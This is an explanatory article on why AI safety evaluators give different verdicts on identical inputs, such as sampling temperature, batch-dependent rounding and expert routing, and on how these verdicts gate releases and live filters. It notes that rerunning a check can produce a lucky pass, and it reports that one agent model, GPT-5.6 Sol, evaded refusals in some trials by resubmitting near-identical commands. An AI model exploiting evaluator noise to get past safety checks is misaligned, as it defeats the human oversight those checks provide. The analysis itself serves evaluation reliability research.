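# Nondeterminism in AI evaluators used for safety decisions and how it can be exploited

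## What is an AI evaluator, and which safety decisions depend on its verdict?

An AI evaluator is an AI model that reads what another AI system received or wrote and returns a verdict on it, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Engineers also call it a judge, a grader or a classifier. AI companies use evaluators to test models before release, look for weaknesses and screen live conversations. Many evaluators are nondeterministic, meaning they can return different verdicts for the same input under the same settings. Safety decisions often depend on these verdicts, so a developer or user who can repeat the check, or choose which result counts, may pass by luck.

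Free-form text is hard to grade automatically without a language model. Older measures score a reply by its similarity to a reference text, but similarity does not capture what people value in an answer (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*). Expert reviewers do capture it, but they are too expensive and slow to grade thousands of replies for every new model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls language models acting as judges the primary way to evaluate safety at scale.

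### Three kinds of evaluator

The most flexible kind is a general large language model with a prompt that tells it what to grade and how. Biskupski and Kleber define a judge as one model combined with one prompt, so changing the prompt makes a new judge. They tried 37 models with five prompt designs and found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as R = P(X, C), where X is the material to grade, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples) and R is the result. With one item in X the judge gives a score or label, with two it picks a winner, and with more it produces a ranking. Safety checks mostly grade one item at a time, while much of the research on reliability uses pairs, so the findings do not always apply to safety checks. The formula also omits nondeterminism, since an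 ordinary function returns the same R every time for the same X and C. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines a single judgment as a random draw from the judge's possible outputs, which fits actual behaviour better.

Other evaluators are classifiers trained specifically to assign safety labels. Meta's Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian output "yes" or "no". These classifiers tend to be smaller than the leading general models, which suits them to checking traffic as it arrives. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 general and safety-specific judges and found that they mostly kept to their built-in notion of safety when the instructions departed from it. This may weaken the usual argument for using a general model, which is that an operator can change the safety policy by editing the prompt.

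A third design returns a probability for each predefined answer and leaves the decision to a separate rule. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes such a filter for Bangla. It refuses a request if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the request for review if no label has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. A stricter setting refuses from 0.35, for operators who want to catch more unsafe requests.

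These designs overlap. Llama Guard is itself a language model, and an operator can use the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score. How informative that score is depends on the model. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), the probabilities from a guard that outputs only a label were within about 4 percentage points of its real accuracy on average, while a guard that wrote out its reasoning first put 99.8% of its scores at practically zero or one. A score of 0.99 from the second guard does not mean that 99 runs in 100 would agree, because it measures how firmly the verdict follows from the reasoning the model has just written, and another run may produce different reasoning.

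### From one item to a gate

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot answers with a warning and some chemistry. To check whether the answer is acceptable, the tester gives it to an AI judge. The judge prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) is typical. It contains, in order, a safety policy, the user's question, and the chatbot's answer, with an instruction to classify the answer as safe or unsafe. The judge responds in text, often with a short explanation and an answer field in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Ordinary software called a parser then finds the answer field and records a verdict.

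*Jagged Judges* also has a version that asks the judge for a score from 1 (completely safe) to 5. Someone then has to choose a cutoff for passing, and the natural place is between level 2 ("mostly safe") and level 3 ("moderately unsafe"). With that cutoff, the verdict on an answer changes if its score varies between 2 and 3, but not if it varies between 4 and 5.

The parser can decide results. Biskupski and Kleber found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes left off closing brackets, so they rewrote their parser to tolerate this. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of outputs from a later Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained no verdict that the parser could read. Ayyagari then switched to a setting that forces a fixed output format. A tester who gets an unreadable output can count it as a failure, leave the item out or ask again. Each choice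 gives a different total, and asking again produces a new verdict.

The tester repeats the process for, say, 200 items and computes the share that passed. If the threshold is 95%, the system needs at least 190 passes. A gate is the decision that follows from comparing the share with the threshold, such as whether to release or hold back a system, or allow or block an action. Some gates don't involve adding up results. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions before they happen, the judge is prompted to give each action one of four verdicts (allow, warn, block or review).

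### Where the verdicts count

AI evaluators are best known for their use in release testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model launched in September, reports a safe completion rate, which is how often the model's responses and actions stayed within policy on deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes an "autograder" for tests of this type, which checks that a reply is not unsafe and that the model has not refused a harmless request. The system card also mentions "blocking" alignment evaluations, which can keep a new model from being used inside the company.

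Evaluation scores usually don't determine safety decisions automatically. OpenAI calls its evaluation results "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). Later in September, the company shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Internal tests can therefore stop a major release, but Rai does not describe how OpenAI graded them, so the case is not evidence that an AI verdict swayed the decision.

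In automated red-teaming, one model attacks or provokes the system under test and another grades what happens. Anthropic's behavioural audit works roughly this way. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of third-party notes, an investigator model runs 2,300 sessions against each new model, and a separate judge model scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions. Anthropic used the audit to report that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. Running that many sessions should largely cancel out random error in individual scores, but it would not remove a consistent bias in the judge model.

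Live filtering puts the evaluator between a user and an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that flag risky biology requests to Claude Fable 5, which are then passed to a model with weaker biological skills. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar check called Auto-review, in which a second model can block an AI agent's command. In OpenAI's tests of what agents do after a refusal, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of trials at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by submitting nearly the same command again. AI agents, as well as people, can therefore rerun a check.

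Legal compliance currently has the weakest link to AI evaluators' verdicts. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its safety practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The legal thresholds it refers to concern computing power, which can be measured without a judge model. AI verdicts can form part of the evidence that a company tests its models. A contract could go further and make payment depend on a passing grade. Some scholars, including O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, discuss rules that would take effect only once AI can automate compliance.

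### False passes and false alarms

An evaluator can clear something that should have failed (a false pass) or fail something harmless (a false alarm). Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. For example, the stricter setting of the Bangla filter catches more unsafe requests but will also refuse more harmless ones.

False alarms and false passes rarely do equal harm. A false alarm in a release test delays the release and prompts another review, while a false pass can release a dangerous model to every user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It deliberately set the classifier's boundary to catch some requests that were very likely benign. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests.

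False alarms still matter, if only because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Operators therefore tend to allow only a very low false-alarm rate and accept that the filter will miss more harmful requests. With a 1% limit, the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful content.

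Random variation produces both errors, but people are less likely to correct a mistaken pass, because hardly anyone reruns the evaluator after a pass. A developer whose model fails has every reason to question the result and run the test again, and a user whose request is refused can resubmit it.

### Four things that look alike

When a safety result changes from one day to the next, the cause may have little to do with nondeterminism in the evaluator. The literature uses words like "unstable" and "unreliable" for several problems that need different remedies.

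| Problem | What happens | Does averaging reruns of the evaluator help? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between identical runs | Same input, same settings, different verdict | Yes |
| Bias | The evaluator errs in a consistent direction | No |
| Sensitivity to wording | The verdict changes with phrasing or order, though the meaning is the same | No |
| Variation in the tested system | The tested model writes a different reply | No; the tester needs fresh replies |

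*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Rerunning such a judge a hundred times would make its average verdict more precise but would not remove this bias.

A judge that gives the same verdict on every rerun can still be sensitive to wording. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge wrongly called the refusal unsafe and repeated that verdict in all three reruns. When the researchers moved an irrelevant exception clause to the front of the policy, the verdict changed to safe. The wording of the reply can also change the verdict. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), stylistic wrappers that left a reply's content unchanged altered 19.9% of one judge's verdicts and between 0.4% and 3.5% of most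 others'. Human annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge.

The tested system's output varies too, since a chatbot seldom writes the same answer twice. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeds against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester can separate this variation from evaluator noise by saving one reply and grading it repeatedly.

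Studies do not always separate the causes of changed verdicts. Yagubyan asked judges to compare the same two answers 50 times but shuffled their order between trials, which can change the verdicts of even a judge with no randomness. Ayyagari ran each order separately and found that verdicts changed about equally often in both, which is better evidence of true run-to-run variation. The term "flip rate" also has no fixed meaning. In *Style Over Substance* it counts verdicts that change with the wrapper, and in *ProbGuard* (2026) it counts safe/unsafe decisions that change with the number of replies sampled from the tested model. Neither figure measures how often an evaluator changes its verdict when given an identical item again.

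### Borderline items near a threshold

If an item passes with probability p on any single run, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is about 2% for an item that passes 99% of the time and 50%, the maximum, for one that passes half the time. Yagubyan found that many comparisons never changed in 50 trials, while a few came close to a coin toss. The average disagreement rate over all items therefore understates how uncertain the close calls are.

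How much those close calls affect the gate depends on how far the system's expected total is from the threshold. In the earlier test with 200 items and a threshold of 190, suppose that 180 items always pass and 20 pass half the time. The system needs at least ten of those 20 to pass, which happens in about 59% of runs, so its release after a single run is close to a coin toss. If instead 170 items always pass, 20 pass half the time and ten always fail, the system needs all 20 uncertain items to pass. The evaluator is just as noisy as before, but the system now passes the test only about once in a million runs.

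A live filter decides on each request separately, so clear verdicts on other requests don't make a doubtful one more reliable. For example, a harmful request could have a 20% chance of passing on each independent attempt even if the filter is very accurate on average.

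## Why does the same evaluator give different verdicts on the same input?

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Verdicts can vary because the software picks at random, because the scores change slightly from one run to the next, or because someone has changed the model or the software around it.

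### Random sampling

Most services pick each token by a weighted lottery, and the temperature controls how strongly the lottery favours the leading token. The software divides the logits by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose a judge has only two possible answers, "pass" and "fail", and the logit for "pass" is higher by a gap g. Then:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

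If a judge's logit for "pass" is 0.4 higher than its logit for "fail", it passes the item with probability 0.60 at temperature T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.2. Two runs would disagree 48% of the time at T = 1 and 21% of the time at T = 0.2. If the gap is 4, the judge passes the item 98% of the time even at T = 1. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate, since a judge whose leading answer is wrong will give that wrong answer more often.

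Filters that compare a probability with a fixed cutoff, such as the Bangla filter, don't use random sampling, but their decisions can still change when a probability close to the cutoff shifts slightly.

Testers sometimes set a seed, the starting number for the formula that produces the random draws, because the same seed should give the same draws. In an example from the AI company Cohere's documentation, two requests for a random word with the same seed both return "onomatopoeia". However, a seed doesn't fix the probabilities. Suppose the software passes an item when a draw between 0 and 1 falls below P(pass). A draw of 0.598 passes the item if P(pass) is 0.599 and fails it if a rounding difference lowers P(pass) to 0.597. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add that changing the order of calculations can also alter the sequence of draws.

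If the tester's software doesn't set a temperature, the provider's default applies. Anthropic's API documentation lists a default of 1.0, and Cohere's lists 0.3. An item with a gap of 0.4 would pass 60% of the time at 1.0 and 79% of the time at 0.3. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests consistently, ran its main judge at temperature 0 but set no temperature for its second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which therefore ran at 1.0.

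Software can also ignore a temperature of 0 that the tester set. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes such a bug in Agno's tools for building AI agents. The code treated 0 as if the user had left the field empty, so requests to Claude ran at the default of about 1.0, even though a tester's records would have shown 0.

*M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, reports that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has a temperature setting. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that any value other than the default now produces an error. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, instead warns in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that the model will ignore the setting, which, unlike an error, wouldn't alert the tester to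 the problem.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit instead of sampling at random. This makes verdicts more consistent, but some still change. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate as a judge fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Yagubyan thinks the remaining flips probably come from the provider's systems, though shuffling the order of the answers may also have contributed. Anthropic's documentation warns that results won't be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

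The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the computer drops the 0.1 because it can't store enough digits to add it to such a large number. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. When the lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, it got 102 different totals.

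A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. Someone can therefore send the same request twice and get slightly different logits because other users' requests changed the batch size.

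Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

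Before this, many engineers blamed parallel processing. A graphics chip (GPU) does thousands of calculations at once, and if its cores finish in an unpredictable order, it might also add the results in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post on Thinking Machines Lab's findings, wrote that he had believed it "like many others". The lab agrees that some GPU programs behave this way, but says that the ones a language model normally uses to produce text do not. It multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. If the lab is right, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would always return the same answers. Yuan and colleagues' measurements hold under either explanation, because the team changed the batch size and hardware directly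 and recorded what happened.

Later experiments support the lab's diagnosis. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran texts through small models twice, one at a time, and the models' preferred tokens never changed. Some of those tokens did change when they ran the same texts in a batch. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, gave a small Qwen model 3,380 questions in maths, coding and general knowledge at temperature 0. Sending the same questions in a different order changed the text of 29% of the answers and switched 1.7% of them between right and wrong. With batch-invariant kernels, reordering changed nothing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the team behind a widely used program for running models, also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism.

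Rane graded the answers with fixed rules rather than an AI judge, so the 1.7% does not measure how often evaluators change their verdicts. But an AI judge runs on the same kind of software as other language models, and the same arithmetic applies to its output.

The effect can also disappear by coincidence. In one of the models that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, batching made no difference to texts of 512 tokens. With texts of 384 tokens, it shifted the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32. A tester who checks a judge with prompts of only one length may wrongly conclude that it is deterministic.

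### Expert routing and hardware

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts have almost the same score, a rounding difference can swap one for the other. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how this amplifies the rounding error by sending the token through a different calculation.

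Routing does change in practice. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) compared a model's choices of experts when it processed prompts in batches and one at a time. For a given token and layer, the model chose the same set of experts 94% of the time. Two ways of processing a single prompt without batching matched about as often, at 94.9%, so batching seems to be just one of several changes in calculation that can change a close routing decision.

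It is harder to establish whether this makes verdicts less stable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran prompts in batches whose make-up varied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, gave three or four different answers each time they repeated the experiment. Qwen3-30B, also a mixture-of-experts model, gave two, but so did Qwen3-14B, which has no experts. The models also differed in size and other respects, and the researchers didn't record which experts were used.

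An older theory is that users' requests compete for experts. In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert can process only a limited number of tokens and drops any that arrive once it is full, as *OpenMoE* (2024) explains. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set*, suggested that GPT-4 worked this way, so one person's tokens could push out another's. They cited *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), which describes tokens losing their places to others. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design, so the theory remains a guess. The Feynman experiment suggests that competition isn't needed to explain such variation, because Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model and fixing the order of addition made all its answers identical.

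Hardware also matters, because different chips round intermediate results differently. *IsoMoE* (2026) gives this as a main reason outputs change between machines. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. Across the 12 combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a maths exam had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The exam has only 30 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points.

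Batching, expert routing and hardware differences are plausible but unproven causes of changing verdicts on commercial services. Ayyagari, who lists all three as hypotheses, found that judges on Google's cloud changed their verdicts at temperature 0 even though the reported model version stayed the same. An outside tester can't see which requests share a batch or which chip runs them. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, three of the four models run on the researchers' own machines showed no variation at temperature 0, while a model hosted by an outside company still varied. Other users' traffic could explain this difference, but the hosted model was not one of the four run locally, and the fourth local model varied slightly more than the hosted one.

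### Near-ties and written reasoning

Rounding errors are small, so they normally change a token only when the top two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 steps of a small Qwen model run alone and in batches of 32. The leading token changed at 62 steps, and in every case the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05. Only 4.3% of all steps had a gap that small.

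The errors grow when the computer stores numbers with fewer digits. In the same study, they were eight times as large in bfloat16, a compact format common in AI, as in the slightly more precise float16. Even in bfloat16, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap were at most 0.375. On a judge with errors of this size, the earlier item with a gap of 0.4 would pass almost every time at temperature 0, but fail 40% of the time at temperature 1. An item with a gap of 0.03 could still pass on one run and fail on another at temperature 0.

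Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie at which two runs of a reasoning model diverged. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so the model continued with "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so it continued with "have".

Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict have many more chances to hit a near-tie. If a judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning, and each token independently has the 0.19% chance of changing that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, the chance that at least one changes is about 61%. The judge then continues from a different text, and the difference can grow. In one of Rane's maths problems, the model correctly answered 26 after each of three restarts. Rane then switched on a speed feature that in theory leaves answers unchanged. The new response matched the old one for nearly half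 its length, then included one extra word, and the calculation that followed gave the wrong answer, 13.

Most changes in wording are harmless, as the gap between Rane's 29% and 1.7% shows, but long answers are riskier. With speed features of this kind switched on, 4.5% to 6.5% of results changed on a set of difficult maths problems, compared with at most 0.4% on a general knowledge test with short answers. Ayyagari puts a typical judge's explanation at a few hundred tokens, much shorter than many maths solutions, so the effect on safety judges may be smaller.

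Written reasoning also explains how a judge can give a score close to zero or one in every run and still change its verdict between runs. Suppose the reasoning describes a reply as harmless in 70% of runs, and the judge then passes it with probability 0.99. In the other 30%, the reasoning describes a danger, and the judge passes the reply with probability 0.01. The overall chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%, so two independent runs disagree about 42% of the time.

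### Changes that only look random

A provider can point a model's name to a newer version without the tester noticing, and the newer version may judge differently. When Ayyagari used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then Sonnet 4.6 to rank ten models, the two judges disagreed about the order of roughly five of the 45 pairs. Unlike random variation, which goes back and forth between runs, an update changes some verdicts on a particular day and they stay changed. A tester who reruns a judge ten times in one afternoon will probably miss the update.

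Default settings can change too. Anthropic lowered the default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models, according to its *Release Notes*. This setting excludes the least likely tokens from sampling. Suppose a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 99.5% and "safe" 0.5%. It would return "safe" about once in 200 runs under the old default and never under the new one.

Faults in the software that runs a model can also change an evaluator's verdicts. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a comment that Willison reposted, that every server was running the same software and an unchanged copy of the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a later case in which the choice of server did matter. In August 2025, the company's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much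 longer texts, which affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Later requests from the same users tended to go to the same wrong server, so someone rerunning a judge could have received several faulty verdicts that agreed with each other.

Another fault that summer affected how the software found the most likely tokens. It sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software for Google's chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. A judge with that fault could return its second choice even on clear-cut items, where the first was far ahead. Anthropic's own tests failed to catch the 2025 problems, and the company says it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

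A recorded verdict can also change because the judge's output breaks off early. The unreadable outputs in Ayyagari's pilot came from a judge that repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit without writing a verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to the very small reasoning allowance chosen for that test. Suppose a judge passes an item whenever it finishes, but a quarter of its outputs break off before the verdict. If the parser records a missing verdict as a fail, two runs will record different verdicts 37.5% of the time.

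A model update can make an old output limit too short. According to the forum post on Opus 4.7, that model can use up to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor for the same text. With the fixed output format that Ayyagari adopted after the pilot, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable.

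## How often do verdicts change between identical runs?

When researchers rerun AI evaluators on identical inputs, usually between 0% and 10% of the verdicts change. Most items get the same verdict every time, while a few pass about as often as they fail.

### Measuring the changes

To measure an item's flip rate, a tester runs the evaluator R times on that item and compares every run with every other run. This makes R(R − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for ten runs. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ:

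flip rate = (pairs with different verdicts) / (R(R − 1)/2)

Suppose an item passes in seven of ten runs. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 7 × 3 = 21 contain one pass and one fail, so the item's flip rate is 47%. This estimates the chance that two new runs would disagree, which is 2p(1 − p) if p is the item's probability of passing. Using the observed pass rate of 0.7 for p gives 42%, which is slightly too low on average because it also compares each run with itself.

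The average over all items is the evaluator's flip rate. Ayyagari uses this definition and splits the rate into the share of items whose verdict changed at least once and the flip rate among those items, which multiply to give the overall rate. In Ayyagari's main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of items. The flip rate among those items was 39.6%, so the overall rate was about 4.9%.

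The share of items that ever change grows with the number of runs. An item that passes 95% of the time has a 23% chance of showing a change within five runs, 40% within ten and 64% within 20, but its expected flip rate is 9.5% regardless of the number of runs. The flip rate among changed items also depends on the number of runs. If one run disagrees with all the others, the item's flip rate is 40% after five runs but only 20% after ten. Studies with different numbers of runs can therefore be compared on their overall flip rates, but not on the share of items that changed or the flip rate among those items.

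### Repeated tests of safety evaluators

The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute publishes aisev, an open-source program for safety testing. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev called its AI grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider's default temperature of 1.0 applied. Verdicts on items near the boundary between pass and fail then changed from run to run. For the least stable item, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 identical runs, so passes and fails were almost evenly split.

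When Tamba then made the grader choose the most likely token at every step, its verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. The experiment used 690 calls to models from two providers, with five sampling settings. Because the seven items were all borderline, the results show how unstable verdicts on hard cases can be, but not how many of aisev's verdicts would change in an ordinary test.

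Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, used a broader mix of items. They mainly studied deliberate attacks on evaluators, but first measured how often each evaluator changed its decision without an attack. They took 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones and 200 emails, half of them phishing, and resubmitted each one twice without changing it. Evaluators could pass, review or block a request, or send it to a support service, and had to classify each email as phishing or legitimate.

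| Evaluator | Decisions that changed, requests | Decisions that changed, emails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Jev | 1.0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 0% |

The first five are general language models. Li and colleagues give their range as 4.0% to 8.6%, which leaves out three of the email results. At 7.5%, GPT-6 Astra would decide about 15 of the 200 requests differently on a second run. Not all of these changes would let something harmful through, since a move from "block" to "review" also counts. The researchers ran every system in its default configuration, so random sampling may explain some of the changes.

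Like the Bangla filter, TypeSafe AI's Jev returns probabilities instead of text. It was much steadier than the language models, but it is not deterministic. Its severity score for a request changed in 75% of the repeats, though this rarely mattered because the score affects the decision only when it crosses 2.0. If an operator moved that cutoff to a value where many scores cluster, the same small variations could change many more decisions.

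Llama Guard 3, which the researchers ran on their own machines, never changed its decision on any of the 200 emails in three runs. At 95% confidence, this result is still compatible with the decision changing for up to 1.5% of similar emails over three runs.

Two smaller pieces of evidence show how much safety evaluators can differ in consistency. In two tests in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to refusals, the tested model wrote exactly the same 100 replies when rerun, but between three and seven of the judge's verdicts changed. The judge in *The Safety Operator* (2026) was far more consistent. At temperature 0, it gave the same answer in all five runs for 99.79% of items, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 0.1%. That judge only classified replies as giving the requested information or refusing, which may be easier than judging whether the information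 is dangerous. Even so, its answers varied between runs on 0.38% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.04% of harmless ones.

### Differences between judges

Ayyagari's experiment was much larger, at roughly half a million verdicts, but it did not test safety. Ten AI models answered general prompts from two benchmarks, 500 from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari saved the answers and had four AI judges compare each one with a fixed reference answer. The judges could prefer either answer or call a tie. All four ran at temperature 0, and Ayyagari repeated each comparison ten times. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not complete AlpacaEval 2.

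| Judge | Benchmark | Flip rate | Items that ever changed | Flip rate among those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 0.13% | about 0.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AlpacaEval 2 | 0.24% | about 0.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Arena-Hard | 3.57% | about 9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena-Hard | 4.94% | 12.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 5.16% | about 14% | 37.8% |
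| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AlpacaEval 2 | 5.29% | 13.5% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.71% | about 24% | 40.3% |

The approximate figures are the overall flip rate divided by the flip rate among items whose verdict changed. They show that the judges differ mainly in how many items get inconsistent verdicts. Haiku changed its verdict on very few items, but on those it was almost as unpredictable as the other judges.

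The values in the last column are also far above the 20% that a single dissenting verdict in ten runs would give. On Arena-Hard, only 26% of Gemini's unstable items had a single dissenting verdict, and half were split 7–3 or more evenly. Ayyagari calculates that if every possible split were equally common, the average after ten runs would be about 41%, which is close to the result for most of the judges.

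These rates may not carry over to safety tests. People often have only weak reasons for preferring one good answer to another, while many safety items are plainly harmful or harmless. With the same judge, the flip rate could be much lower on a safety test of mostly clear cases and higher on one of difficult cases. All four judges also ran on Google's cloud, so other services may give different results. Ayyagari adds that the service may have reused some stored verdicts instead of computing new ones, in which case the true flip rates are higher.

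Earlier research points to a similar range at temperature 0 and much more variation at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

### A low average can hide near coin-flips

Two very different judges can have the same average flip rate of 5%. Suppose both grade 200 items. The first passes each item 97.4% of the time, so every item has a small chance of failing. The second always gives the same verdict on 180 items and passes the other 20 half the time.

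Ten runs would distinguish the two judges, although their average flip rates would not. The first judge would change its verdict at least once on about 23% of items, with a flip rate of about 22% among those items. The second would do so on about 10% of items, with a flip rate of 50% among them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict on 12.5% of items, with a flip rate of 39.6% among them, which is much closer to the second pattern.

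Numerical scores can also change between identical runs. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which an AI judge scored 30 replies for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) on a scale from −10 to 10. The judge scored each reply five times at each of three temperatures. At temperature 0.5, the standard deviation of a reply's scores averaged 0.59 points, but the median standard deviation was zero, so at least half the replies got the same score every time. At temperature 1, the average rose to 1.01 and the median to 0.45.

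When an evaluator's verdicts on the same input are split almost evenly, one run is almost no help in predicting the next. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 runs before a majority vote had a 95% chance of matching the result of 50 runs.

### When noise averages out of a total

Many safety tests report a total, such as the share of replies that passed. In a total, some changes from pass to fail cancel changes from fail to pass. How much noise remains depends on the flip rate F and the number of items N. If verdicts on different items vary independently, the typical difference between two runs' pass rates is:

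√(F / N)

The formula follows from the flip rate's definition. An item that passes with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of passes in one run. It adds twice that, 2p(1 − p), to the variance of the difference between two runs, and this is also the item's flip rate. Summing over all N items gives F × N, and dividing by N² converts the variance of the difference in passes into the variance of the difference in pass rates.

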